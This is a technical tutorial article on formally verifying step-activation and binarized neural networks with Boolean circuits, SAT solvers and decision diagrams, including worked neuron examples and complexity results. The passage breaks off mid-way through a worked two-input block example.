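# Verifying neural networks with Boolean circuits: step activations and the limits of Boolean encodings

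## Step-activation networks, Boolean functions and verification

Neural network verification means proving mathematically that a trained neural network behaves as required on every input in some set. A neural network is a function made of many small arithmetic units, called neurons, whose numerical settings come from training on examples. Testing the network on a sample of inputs can reveal mistakes but cannot rule out mistakes on the remaining inputs. A proof can rule them out if both the network and the requirement can be written in a language that a proving program accepts.

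Boolean logic is the logic of AND, OR and NOT over variables that are either true or false. If a network's inputs are 0 or 1 and each of its neurons outputs only 0 or 1, a Boolean formula can reproduce its behaviour exactly. The network can then be analysed with what Darwiche (2023), in *Logic for Explainable AI*, describes as a vast computational machinery for Boolean logic, developed over decades.

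A programmer can prove that a routine computes the factorial function because factorial has a mathematical definition, but nobody has such a definition of "a picture of a cat". Albarghouthi (2021), in the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, therefore treats full correctness as unrealistic for most networks and focuses on particular properties, such as the requirement that a slightly brighter photograph of a dog still gets the label "dog".

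### Neurons, layers and activations

A neuron takes a list of numbers x₁, …, xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function σ:

output = σ(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Training chooses the weights w₁, …, wₙ and the bias b. Verification starts afterwards, when they no longer change.

In a network, the output of one neuron serves as an input to others. A feedforward network has no loops, so one can compute its neurons in order, from the inputs to the outputs. Designers usually arrange the neurons in layers, where each layer takes its inputs from the layer before. Recurrent networks contain loops, but Albarghouthi explains that they become feedforward if one knows the length of the input and unrolls the loop into that many copies.

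Three activation functions matter for what follows:

- The step activation gives 1 if the sum is at least 0, and 0 otherwise.
- The sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), rises smoothly from near 0 to near 1.
- The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, gives max(0, z): it replaces negative sums by 0 and leaves the others alone.

Many papers, such as *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Goyal and Dutta, 2026), use a sign version of the step, with outputs +1 and −1. The two versions differ only in notation, since s = 2y − 1 turns a 0/1 value y into a ±1 value s.

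*On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) uses a neuron with inputs A, B and C, weights 1.15, 0.95 and −1.05, and bias −0.52. The table compares the three activations on this neuron, giving its weighted sum (bias included) and its output under each activation for all eight 0/1 inputs.

| A | B | C | Sum | Step | Sigmoid | ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
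| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.52 | 0 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1.57 | 0 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.43 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.62 | 0 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.63 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.42 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.58 | 1 | 0.83 | 1.58 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.53 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

The step activation keeps only the sign of the sum. Sums of 0.43 and 1.58 both become 1, so later neurons receive the same input in either case. Sigmoid and ReLU produce different outputs for these two sums. They are real-valued activations, whose outputs can take a continuum of values, so a single 0/1 variable cannot represent the output of a neuron that uses them.

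### Why the whole network is Boolean

A Boolean function takes a list of 0/1 inputs and returns 0 or 1. A truth table can represent it with one row for each combination of input values, or 2ⁿ rows for n inputs. The columns A, B, C and Step above form the truth table of the example neuron.

In a loop-free network of step-activation neurons whose inputs are all 0 or 1, each output is a Boolean function of the network's inputs. The proof is by induction. Because the network has no loops, its neurons can be ordered so that each one comes after all the neurons that feed it. The first neuron receives only network inputs, which are 0 or 1, and its step activation makes its output 0 or 1. Now suppose that the first k neurons all output 0 or 1. Neuron k + 1 receives only network inputs and outputs of those k neurons, so its inputs are all 0 or 1, and its step activation again gives 0 or 1. Every signal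 between neurons is therefore a bit, and so is each network output.

The argument does not use the weights, so a network with real-valued parameters still computes a purely Boolean function, as Shi and colleagues point out. Each neuron computes a real-valued weighted sum, but the step activation converts that sum to a binary output.

To see this in a network of two neurons, let H be the output of the neuron in the table, and let a second neuron take inputs H and A with weights 2.3 and −2.1 and bias −0.4. Its sum is 1.9 when H = 1 and A = 0, and negative in the other three cases, so it outputs 1 exactly when H is 1 and A is 0. In the table, the only row with A = 0 and a step output of 1 has B = 1 and C = 0. The network's five real weights and two biases can therefore be replaced by a short logical statement, that the output is 1 if and only if A is 0, B is 1 and C is 0.

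McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, reasoned that a proposition can represent a nerve cell's activity because the cell either fires or does not. In their model, a neuron fires when enough of its excitatory connections are active at once, unless an active inhibitory connection blocks it. For a net without loops, they wrote each neuron's firing as a logical expression in the neurons that feed it, then substituted these expressions into one another until only the input neurons remained. They also proved a converse, that every expression of the kind they had defined describes the behavior of some net. Courbariaux, Hubara and colleagues (2016) returned to two-valued neurons in *Binarized Neural Networks*, training networks with weights and activations restricted to +1 and −1 to save memory and power. They reached a test error of 0.96%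 on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, compared with 0.94% for a conventional network. Hubara, Soudry and El-Yaniv (2016), in a companion paper also called *Binarized Neural Networks*, noted that such networks can run on little more than bit comparisons and bit counts. A year later, Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2017) drew attention to the networks' suitability for proof in *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, which published the first exact Boolean encoding of a deep network.

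These image classifiers take grey levels or colours as inputs rather than single bits. A Boolean description is still possible because the inputs have finitely many values, but it needs more variables. For example, a pixel with 256 levels can be represented by eight 0/1 variables.

### Circuits and satisfiability

A truth table doubles in length with every added input, so for anything beyond a toy a more compact description is necessary. A Boolean circuit is a network of AND, OR and NOT gates that computes a Boolean function. The example neuron needs only a handful of gates, because its truth table agrees with the formula

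(¬C ∧ (A ∨ B)) ∨ (C ∧ A ∧ B)

where ¬ means NOT, ∧ means AND and ∨ means OR. If C is 0, one of A and B is enough to make the neuron output 1; if C is 1, it takes both. Connecting the circuits of individual neurons in the same way as the neurons themselves produces a circuit for the whole network.

A formula is satisfiable if some assignment of true and false to its variables makes it true, and unsatisfiable if none does. Albarghouthi gives an example of each. The formula (p ∨ q) ∧ (¬p ∨ r) is satisfiable, for instance with p and r true and q false. The formula (p ∨ q) ∧ ¬p ∧ ¬q is unsatisfiable, because its last two parts require both p and q to be false, while its first part requires at least one of them to be true.

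A SAT solver is a program that settles this question. It returns a satisfying assignment or reports that none exists, which it establishes by inference rather than by trying every assignment. It can also run out of time or memory before finding an answer. No known method is fast on every formula, and restricting the problem to networks does not remove this difficulty. Goyal and Dutta show that deciding whether a binarized network can output +1 at all is NP-complete, which makes it as hard in the worst case as satisfiability.

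A formula is satisfiable if at least one assignment makes it true, whereas a safety requirement usually concerns all inputs. A formula is valid, meaning true under every assignment, exactly when its negation is unsatisfiable. To prove that a requirement always holds, one therefore uses a solver to search for a case in which it fails, and the proof succeeds if the solver establishes that no such case exists.

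### Verification as a search for a counterexample

Trying every input is infeasible even for tiny images. Shi and colleagues worked with handwritten digits of 16 by 16 black or white pixels, which gives 256 input bits and 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, possible images. A machine that checked a billion billion images per second for the present age of the universe would check fewer than 10³⁶ of them. Restricting the question to images close to a given one makes exhaustive checking feasible only if very few pixels may change. About 2.8 million images differ from a given image in at most three pixels, and a computer can run a small network on all of them. But about 2.8 × 10¹⁷ images differ from it in exactly ten.

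Verification replaces enumeration with a logical search. The requirement takes the form of a specification with two parts: a precondition P, which says which inputs it covers, and a postcondition Q, which says what must be true of the output. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, state the problem for a network f as deciding whether

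for all x: P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x))

where ⇒ means "implies". A counterexample is an input x for which P(x) is true and Q(f(x)) is false. For a step-activation network one can write "P holds, the network computes its output, and Q fails" as a single Boolean formula and pass it to a SAT solver. A satisfying assignment contains a counterexample, which anyone can confirm by running the network on it. If the formula is unsatisfiable, no counterexample exists, and the solver's answer is a proof that the property holds on every input that P covers.

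Take the neuron from the table and the requirement that it output 0 whenever C is 1 and A is 0. The formula to test is

[(¬C ∧ (A ∨ B)) ∨ (C ∧ A ∧ B)] ∧ C ∧ ¬A

The first half of the bracket is false because C is true, and the second half is false because A is false. The formula is therefore unsatisfiable, which proves the requirement for both values of B without evaluating the neuron on either. If the precondition is only that C is 1, the formula no longer includes ¬A and becomes satisfiable. A solver would return A = B = C = 1, and the table confirms that the neuron outputs 1 for that input.

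Using the formula to draw conclusions about the network depends on the encoding being exact, meaning that the formula and the network agree on every input. If the encoding left out some of the network's behaviour, the formula could be unsatisfiable even though a real counterexample existed.

### Three properties

**Robustness** means that no allowed small change to an input changes the network's answer. For 0/1 inputs the natural measure of change is the Hamming distance d(x, x′), the number of positions in which x and x′ differ. A network f is robust at x up to k flips if

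for all x′: d(x, x′) ≤ k ⇒ f(x′) = f(x)

Shi and colleagues also measure this as the distance from x to the nearest input with a different output. For the example neuron, the distance is 2 at (1, 1, 0), because each single flip leaves the output at 1 but switching off both A and B changes it. At (1, 1, 1) it is 1. For images with many grey levels, researchers more often limit how much each pixel may change. Narodytska and colleagues do this, and they compare the network's answer with the image's true label instead of its answer on the unchanged image, so a network that misclassifies the original image already fails their test.

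**Equivalence** of two networks f and g means that they give the same output on every input in their domain:

for all x: f(x) = g(x)

An engineer who compresses a network to fit a small device may want to know whether its behavior has changed. A solver can look for a counterexample, an input on which the original and compressed networks disagree, by working on both at once with shared input variables. Networks with different weights can be equivalent. A step neuron with weights 1, 1 and −1 and bias −1 has the same truth table as the example neuron, although the two would differ under ReLU. Albarghouthi considers it highly unlikely that large networks will agree on every possible input, and suggests requiring agreement only near a chosen set of realistic images.

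**An input-output rule** is a requirement that comes from the task itself. It has the general form already given,

for all x: P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x))

with P and Q supplied by someone who knows the application. The best-known rules concern ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose network takes five measurements of the two aircraft's relative position and motion and recommends one of five actions. The engineers who designed the system formulated nine properties for it. Cordeiro and colleagues cite one: if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". Those measurements are real numbers, so the original rules lie outside the purely Boolean setting, but a rule over 0/1 inputs has the same structure.

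Some rules compare two runs of the same network. Monotonicity, for example, requires that raising a certain input never lowers the output, as when a larger floor area should not reduce the predicted price of a house. For a Boolean function, this means that changing the input from 0 to 1 never changes the output from 1 to 0. The formula for checking such a rule contains two copies of the network, one for each run, and the solver looks for a pair of inputs that breaks the rule.

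## One neuron as a Boolean expression

A threshold function is a Boolean function that a single step-activation neuron can compute. SAT solvers work on formulas rather than weights, so translating a network begins by writing each neuron as a Boolean expression. This is always possible, but the expression's size depends heavily on the kind of expression used and the number of digits in the weights.

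### From weights to a formula

The example neuron of Shi and colleagues, with its bias moved to the other side of the inequality, outputs 1 exactly when

1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52

The table gives this sum for all eight inputs, next to the sum of a simpler neuron with weights 1, 1 and −1.

| A | B | C | 1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C | A + B − C | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
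| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1.05 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.15 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.10 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.05 | 1 | 1 |

To read a formula off a truth table, one writes an AND for each row with output 1, true on that row and no other, and joins these terms with OR:

(¬A ∧ B ∧ ¬C) ∨ (A ∧ ¬B ∧ ¬C) ∨ (A ∧ B ∧ ¬C) ∨ (A ∧ B ∧ C)

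Three of the terms contain ¬C, and together they cover every case in which C is 0 and at least one of A and B is 1. They therefore shrink to ¬C ∧ (A ∨ B), which leaves

(¬C ∧ (A ∨ B)) ∨ (C ∧ A ∧ B)

The integer neuron A + B − C ≥ 1 has the same truth table and therefore the same formula.

Adding 1 to both sides of A + B − C ≥ 1 gives A + B + (1 − C) ≥ 2. Since 1 − C is the value of ¬C, the neuron outputs 1 when at least two of A, B and ¬C are true. A condition that at least k of a given list of 0/1 values are 1 is called a cardinality constraint. The same step removes any negative weight by negating the input, making its weight positive and raising the threshold by that weight. A neuron whose weights are all +1 or −1, as in a binarized network, is therefore a cardinality constraint over its inputs and their negations.

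### Why integer weights suffice

A neuron can be written as a Boolean expression even if its weights are real numbers with infinitely many digits. Its n inputs of 0 or 1 have only 2ⁿ combinations, so it can produce at most 2ⁿ different sums. Unless the output is constant, there is a gap between the largest sum that gives output 0 and the smallest sum that gives output 1.

In the example these two sums are 0.95 and 0.10. Any threshold above 0.10 and no higher than 0.95 leaves the truth table unchanged. If the threshold is at the midpoint, 0.525, every sum is at least 0.425 away from it. Rounding the weights to 1, 1 and −1 moves a sum by at most 0.15 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.25, too little for any sum to cross the threshold. In other neurons the gap may be too narrow for rounding to whole numbers. One can instead round the weights to fractions, which can be as close to the original weights as needed,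 and then multiply everything by a common denominator to get integers.

The integers can be large. Håstad (1994), in *On the size of weights for threshold gates*, gives a proof of an upper bound that he traces to Saburo Muroga's work on threshold logic. Every threshold function of n inputs has integer weights no larger than

(n + 1)^((n+1)/2) / 2ⁿ

This is for inputs written as −1 and +1. Changing to 0/1 inputs at most doubles the weights, which costs one more bit each.

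The proof starts by scaling the neuron so that every sum, bias included, is at least 1 or at most −1. Among all weights that satisfy this and compute the right function, it chooses a set for which as many sums as possible are exactly 1 or −1. These equations determine the weights and bias completely. Otherwise, one could change the weights while keeping these sums fixed until another sum reached 1 or −1, contradicting the choice. The weights and bias therefore solve n + 1 linear equations in n + 1 unknowns, with every coefficient and right-hand side equal to 1 or −1. Cramer's rule expresses each unknown as a ratio of two determinants with a shared denominator, and multiplying by that denominator leaves integers. Hadamard's inequality limits a determinant of this size with entries ±1 to (n + 1)^((n+1)/2). All these determinants are divisible by 2ⁿ, so one can cancel that factor.

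A counting argument shows that some threshold functions need about n/2 bits per weight. There are at least 2^(n²/2) threshold functions of n inputs, but n weights of b bits each can represent only about 2^(nb) of them. One function that needs weights this long is the comparison of two binary numbers with n/2 digits each.

Håstad came close to the upper bound with a function for which n is a power of two. Its n = 2ᵐ inputs list the values of some function f on m bits. For every subset of the m bits there is a parity function, the product of those bits in ±1 form, and the correlation between f and that parity function is a linear expression in the inputs. Håstad listed the subsets from small to large and defined the output as the sign of the last correlation in the list that is not zero. A single neuron can compute this if the weight on each correlation is large enough to outweigh all the earlier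 ones. He proved that such growth is unavoidable: at a subset of k bits, the weight must exceed 2^(k−1) − 1 times the one before it. Multiplying these factors together shows that, for n ≥ 8, every integer weight of the neuron must have absolute value at least

2^((n log₂ n)/2 − n) · e^(−4nᶜ) / (2n), where c = log₂(3/2) ≈ 0.585

Both bounds, measured in bits, grow like (n/2) log₂ n. For a neuron with 256 inputs, Muroga's upper bound is about 773 bits per weight, and Håstad's function needs about 611. These figures are for the worst case. Håstad remarks that for weights drawn at random from a sphere, integers whose length in bits is proportional to n suffice with very high probability.

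The proof that small weights exist refers to all 2ⁿ sums, so it does not provide a fast way to find them. Håstad (2025), in *Efficiently finding small representations for LTFs*, gives a polynomial-time method that repeatedly shortens a neuron's integer weights, whatever their length, without changing the function. It guarantees weights of at most 4n² + 4n bits. For 256 inputs that is 263,168 bits, far above the 773 that suffice, but he hopes that a tuned version would do considerably better in practice.

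### Gates as neurons and neurons as circuits

Each basic logic gate is a single neuron:

- x AND y is x + y ≥ 2.
- x OR y is x + y ≥ 1.
- NOT x is −x ≥ 0.

A single neuron with a step activation cannot compute exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of x and y is 1. Suppose weights u and v and a threshold t did compute it. The input (0, 0) must give 0, so t > 0. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) must give 1, so u ≥ t and v ≥ t. Then u + v ≥ 2t > t, so the neuron outputs 1 on (1, 1), where XOR is 0.

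Two layers are enough to compute the XOR of Boolean inputs x and y. In the first layer, h₁ outputs 1 when x + y ≥ 1, and h₂ outputs 1 when x + y ≥ 2. The output neuron tests whether h₁ − h₂ ≥ 1.

| x | y | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ − h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The construction extends to the parity of n inputs, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. Let neuron hₖ output 1 when at least k inputs are 1. The alternating sum h₁ − h₂ + h₃ − … then equals the parity, so n + 1 neurons in two layers compute it.

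Replacing each gate in a circuit of s gates with its neuron gives a step network of s neurons with the same wiring. Step networks can therefore compute every Boolean function. For the same reason, deciding whether a step network can output 1 is as hard as satisfiability.

The opposite translation replaces a neuron with a circuit that does its arithmetic. Suppose the weights are positive integers of b bits, after negating inputs where necessary. Multiplying a weight by a 0/1 input needs no gates, because each 1 in the weight's binary form becomes a copy of the input. The circuit then adds the n resulting numbers, one per input, and compares the total with the threshold. Adding two numbers takes about five gates per binary digit, if XOR counts as one gate, so the circuit has on the order of n·b gates. With 256 inputs and 773-bit weights, that is about a million gates. If all the weights are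 1, the circuit only has to count the inputs that are 1, and about 1,260 gates are enough.

Muroga's bound limits b to the order of n log n whatever the original weights were, so an equivalent circuit with on the order of n² log n gates always exists. Step networks and Boolean circuits can therefore be converted into each other with only polynomial growth in size.

The number of layers behaves differently, because one neuron reads all n inputs at once, while a circuit of two-input gates needs at least log₂ n layers before its output can depend on all of them. Complexity theorists therefore study threshold circuits as a separate model. The class TC⁰ contains the Boolean functions that threshold circuits can compute with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates polynomial in n. It includes parity, which the two-layer network above computes. In *On the computational power of sigmoid versus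 boolean threshold circuits*, Maass, Schnitger and Sontag proved that sigmoid and step circuits of any given constant depth compute exactly the same Boolean functions if their size and weights are polynomially bounded, so sigmoid activations do not enlarge TC⁰ under these limits. Among circuits of depth two and constant size, however, sigmoid circuits are strictly more powerful.

### How long the expression is

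The choice of expression can affect the size of the representation more than the neuron does. For example, the majority of 21 inputs is 1 when at least 11 of them are 1. A neuron can compute this with 21 weights of 1 and a threshold of 11, but the truth table has 2,097,152 rows.

Written as an OR of ANDs, the majority function on 21 inputs needs 352,716 terms, one for each way of choosing 11 inputs from 21. When exactly 11 inputs are 1, some term must be true, and that term must include all 11 of them. If it left one out, it would stay true when that input changed to 0, and the formula would wrongly output 1 with only ten ones. Different sets of 11 therefore need different terms, so no shorter list works. An AND of ORs needs just as many clauses, since majority is 0 exactly when at least 11 inputs are 0, and the same argument applies with 0 and 1 exchanged.

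An adding circuit is far smaller. A full adder counts the ones among three bits and outputs the count as a two-digit binary number, using five gates. A half adder does the same for two bits with two gates. Sixteen full adders and two half adders reduce the 21 inputs to a five-digit binary count, and four more gates test whether the count is at least 11. The total is 88 gates, or 156 with each XOR built from AND, OR and NOT.

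The circuit is smaller because it computes each partial count once and reuses it, while the OR of ANDs has to list every way of reaching 11. Formulas for SAT solvers can also reuse partial counts by introducing extra variables for them.

### Decision diagrams and the running sum

An adding circuit is compact, but some questions are hard to answer from it, such as how many input combinations make the output 1. An ordered binary decision diagram (OBDD) makes this counting easy. It is a graph in which each node tests one variable and has two outgoing edges, one for 0 and one for 1. Every path tests the variables in the same order and ends at an output of 0 or 1.

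A neuron's diagram tracks the sum so far. The example neuron needs four nodes when its inputs are in the order A, B, C.

| Node | Variable tested | Sum on arrival | If 0 | If 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | Node 2 | Node 3 |
| 2 | B | 0 | Output 0 | Node 4 |
| 3 | B | 1.15 | Node 4 | Output 1 |
| 4 | C | 0.95 or 1.15 | Output 1 | Output 0 |

Some paths end without testing C. If A and B are both 0, the sum is 0 and C can only lower it, so the output is 0. If A and B are both 1, the sum is 2.10 and stays above 0.52 even after subtracting 1.05, so the output is 1.

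Two paths also merge. The sum before C is 0.95 with only B on and 1.15 with only A on, but for each value of C, both sums give the same output. Any sum that is at least 0.52 and less than 1.57 reaches the threshold when C is 0 and falls below it when C is 1, so one node can represent all of these sums.

Chan and Darwiche built the algorithm in *Reasoning about Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2003) on these equivalence intervals. They designed it for naive Bayes classifiers, which estimate the probability of a class by adding one number for each observed feature and output yes if the total passes a threshold. A neuron with a step activation has the same form. The algorithm explores the inputs depth first. After finishing a node, it computes and stores the node's interval, using the intervals of its two children. When a later path reaches the same depth with a sum inside a stored interval, the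 algorithm links to the existing node instead of building a new one.

This gives two limits on the number of nodes at each level of the diagram. After k inputs there are at most 2ᵏ different paths, so there are at most 2ᵏ nodes. The remaining n − k inputs can add at most 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ different amounts, which divide the number line into at most 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ + 1 intervals, so there are also at most 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ + 1 nodes. The first limit is smaller near the top of the diagram and the second is smaller near the bottom. They are about equal in the middle, and the whole diagram has O(2^(n/2)) nodes, or at most a constant times 2^(n/2).

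Chan and Darwiche tested the method on random classifiers. With 30 inputs, there are about a billion possible input combinations, and the exact bound on diagram size is 98,317 nodes. The diagrams had 66,160 nodes on average with the inputs in random order, and 50,100 with the least influential inputs first. Chan and Darwiche expected the method to reach about 50 inputs. For 256 inputs, 2^(n/2) is 2¹²⁸, about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

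Small integer weights give a much better bound. Let W be the sum of the absolute values of the weights and the threshold. The running sum is always an integer and can take at most about 2W relevant values, so one can lay out a grid with a row for each input and a column for each possible sum. From each cell, the 0-edge goes straight down to the next row, and the 1-edge goes down and sideways by the weight of the current input. This grid is an OBDD, though some of its cells can be removed or merged. Shi and colleagues give the bound as O(nW) nodes and O(nW) time.

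For the majority function on 21 inputs, the running sum is the number of ones so far. The OBDD needs one node for each combination of 0 to 10 ones and 0 to 10 zeros, because the answer is settled as soon as either count reaches 11. This gives 11 × 11 = 121 nodes. Any function of n inputs that depends only on the number of ones has an OBDD with on the order of n² nodes.

The order of the variables can make an exponential difference to the diagram's size. Hosaka, Takenaga and Yajima (1994), in *On the Size of Ordered Binary Decision Diagrams Representing Threshold Functions*, considered a neuron whose weights are the powers of two from 1 to 2^(n/2−1), each used twice, with a threshold of half their total. If the diagram tests one copy of every weight before any of the second copies, it needs a separate node for each of the 2^(n/2) possible sums of the first copies. If the two copies of each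 weight are adjacent in the order, the number of nodes per level stays constant as n grows.

Reordering does not always help. Hosaka and colleagues also constructed neurons whose OBDD is at least 2^(√n/2) nodes wide in every order, which grows faster than any polynomial. Even so, neurons are a favourable case compared with Boolean functions in general. *The Compilability Thresholds of 2-CNF to OBDD* (2026) notes that almost all Boolean functions have OBDDs of exponential size, and the worst have size on the order of 2ⁿ/n rather than 2^(n/2).

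### Why compiling a neuron is hard

*A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) proves that compiling a naive Bayes classifier into a decision diagram is NP-hard, and the proof carries over to neurons. The proof relies on number partitioning, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether given positive integers a₁, …, aₙ can be split into two groups with equal totals.

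From the integers, build a neuron with inputs sᵢ of −1 or +1 that outputs 1 when

a₁s₁ + … + aₙsₙ ≥ 0

The sign of sᵢ determines which group aᵢ goes into, so a sum of 0 means an equal split. Reversing every sign negates the sum, so the inputs form pairs with opposite sums. If no equal split exists, each pair has one positive and one negative sum, and the neuron outputs 1 on exactly half of the inputs. If an equal split exists, both inputs in its pair have the sum 0 and give output 1, so the neuron outputs 1 on more than half. For example, the integers 4, 2 and 1 have no equal split, and the neuron outputs 1 on four of the eight inputs. The integers 3, 2 and 1 have an equal split because 3 = 2 + 1, and the neuron outputs 1 on five.

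An OBDD gives this count in a single pass from the bottom up. In the diagram of the example neuron, half of the completions from node 4 lead to output 1. This share is 1/4 at node 2, the average of 0 and 1/2, and 3/4 at node 3, the average of 1/2 and 1. Averaging these two gives 1/2 at the top, or four of the eight inputs. If we could always compile a neuron into an OBDD in polynomial time, we could also count in polynomial time and so solve number partitioning.

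The hardness comes from integers with many digits. When the integers are small, number partitioning is easy to solve by tabulating running sums, the same method that gives the O(nW) bound. That bound is pseudo-polynomial, meaning it is polynomial in the magnitude of the weights but exponential in their number of digits. For a neuron that needs hundreds of bits per weight, W is so large that the bound is useless.

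Some questions about a neuron are easy to answer whatever its weights. It can output 1 if and only if it does so when every input with a positive weight is 1 and the others are 0. The fewest flips that change its output can be found by flipping inputs one at a time, starting with the one that moves the sum furthest towards the threshold, until the output changes. But Kennedy, Kindo and Choi (2023) proved in *On Training Neurons with Bounded Compilations* that, even for one neuron, it is NP-complete to decide whether any input brings the sum within a given distance of the threshold.

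Deciding whether two lists of weights define the same neuron is also hard. Håstad notes in a 2025 paper that this problem is coNP-complete, which makes it as hard as proving a formula unsatisfiable. For example, two neurons with ±1 inputs and the same even weights, but with biases of +1 and −1, differ only on inputs whose weighted sum is exactly 0. Finding such an input is again number partitioning.

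### Fewer digits, smaller diagrams

One remedy is to shorten the long weights that cause the problem. Multiplying the weights by a constant and dropping the remaining fractions gives an integer neuron, to which the O(nW) construction applies.

Shi and colleagues measured how much accuracy this loses. They trained a single neuron with 256 inputs to tell zeros from ones in their black-and-white digit images. They varied the number of digits kept in the weights and averaged the results over ten training runs with different random starting points. Accuracy on the test images was around 97.8% with one digit and 98.6% with two. The OBDD grew exponentially with the number of digits, as expected when each further digit multiplies W by about ten. With five digits, all ten compilations ran out of memory. The averages over all 45 pairs of digit classes showed a similar pattern.

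One or two digits were thus enough for this task, and using so few made it possible to handle neurons with hundreds of inputs, whereas the earlier algorithm could handle only dozens. But a shortened neuron that is accurate on test images may still disagree with the original on other images, and a proof about it covers the original only if the two are equivalent. It is therefore safer to use the shortened neuron in place of the original. *Polynomial Threshold Functions of Bounded Tree-Width* (2025) shows that polynomial-size OBDDs can approximate a family of Bayesian classifiers that includes naive Bayes. This avoids the exponential growth, but a proof about an approximate OBDD may likewise not hold for the original classifier.

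Kennedy and colleagues considered cutting digits after training much less principled than their own approach, which makes small weights part of the training problem. They set a limit B on W and looked for the best integer weights within it. This is NP-hard if "best" means the smallest squared error on the training examples. Training is no longer NP-hard if the weights only have to be integers, or if only their total is limited.

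The problem becomes manageable if one fits the neuron as a naive Bayes model, choosing the weights that make the training data most probable. The logarithm of that probability is a sum with one term per weight, so the budget can be divided among the inputs one at a time. For each input and each remaining budget, the algorithm tries every possible weight and stores the best result, which takes O(nB²) time. In experiments, Kennedy and colleagues obtained more accurate neurons with smaller OBDDs. The budget also guarantees the size of the diagram before training begins.

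## Writing a whole network as a formula for a SAT solver

A SAT solver takes a CNF formula as input, so there is no need to build a decision diagram for each neuron. A CNF formula is an AND of clauses, where each clause is an OR of variables or their negations. It can be short even when a decision diagram would be enormous, because it can include extra variables for intermediate results. Narodytska and colleagues used this approach for binarized networks whose weights are all +1 or −1. The neurons in these networks only have to count, so they don't have the long weights that make a neuron hard to compile.

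A binarized network is a chain of blocks, each of which turns one list of ±1 values into another, followed by an output layer that picks a class. The encoding has one formula for each block and joins them with AND:

Block₁(x, h₁) ∧ Block₂(h₁, h₂) ∧ … ∧ Output(hₘ, o)

Here x is the network's input, hᵢ is the list of values block i outputs, and o is the predicted class. Neighbouring blocks share variables in the formula just as they share signals in the network. Net(x, o) stands for the whole formula.

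### Folding normalization into the threshold

Each neuron in a block performs three operations on its inputs x₁, …, xₙ:

1. The linear layer computes y = a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ + b, where each weight aⱼ is +1 or −1 and the bias b is a real number.
2. Batch normalization computes z = α(y − μ)/σ + γ.
3. The sign activation gives +1 if z ≥ 0, and −1 otherwise.

Batch normalization keeps a neuron's sums in a convenient range during training. Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of y on the training data, and α and γ are a scale and a shift learned during training. Once training ends, all four are constants, and σ is positive.

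The output depends only on whether z is at least 0. If α is positive, solving this condition for the weighted sum gives

a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ ≥ μ − b − σγ/α

The left side adds n terms that are each +1 or −1, so it is always an integer. An integer is at least some real number t exactly when it is at least t rounded up. We can therefore replace the right side with the integer C = ⌈μ − b − σγ/α⌉, which combines all the real-valued parameters, without changing the neuron's output on any input.

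If α is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality, so the neuron outputs +1 when the weighted sum is at most ⌊μ − b − σγ/α⌋. Narodytska and colleagues' printed formula for this case rounds down but mistakenly keeps "at least". Jia and Rinard (2020) reverse the inequality in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*. *FINN* (2016), a framework for running binarized networks on reconfigurable chips, instead flips the sign of every weight of such a neuron, which turns "at most" back into "at least". If α is 0, the output is constant and depends only on the sign of γ.

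The next step replaces ±1 values with bits. Let uⱼ be a 0/1 variable with xⱼ = 2uⱼ − 1, and let the literal ℓⱼ be uⱼ if the weight aⱼ is +1 and ¬uⱼ if it is −1. The product aⱼxⱼ is then +1 when ℓⱼ is true and −1 when ℓⱼ is false. If T of the n literals are true, the weighted sum is T − (n − T) = 2T − n. The condition 2T − n ≥ C is the same as T ≥ (C + n)/2, and since T is an integer, one can round up again. With k = ⌈(C + n)/2⌉ and v for the output bit, the whole neuron becomes

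v ⇔ (ℓ₁ + … + ℓₙ ≥ k)

The output is 1 exactly when at least k of the literals are true. If k is 0 or less, the output is always 1, and if k is greater than n, it is always 0.

### A two-input block from start to finish

Narodytska and colleagues illustrate the method with a block that has two inputs and one output. Its weights are 1 and −1, its bias is −0.5, and its normalization parameters are α = 0.12, μ = −0.1, σ = 2 and γ = 0.1. The block computes

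y = x₁ − x₂ − 0.5 and z = 0.06(y + 0.1) + 0.1

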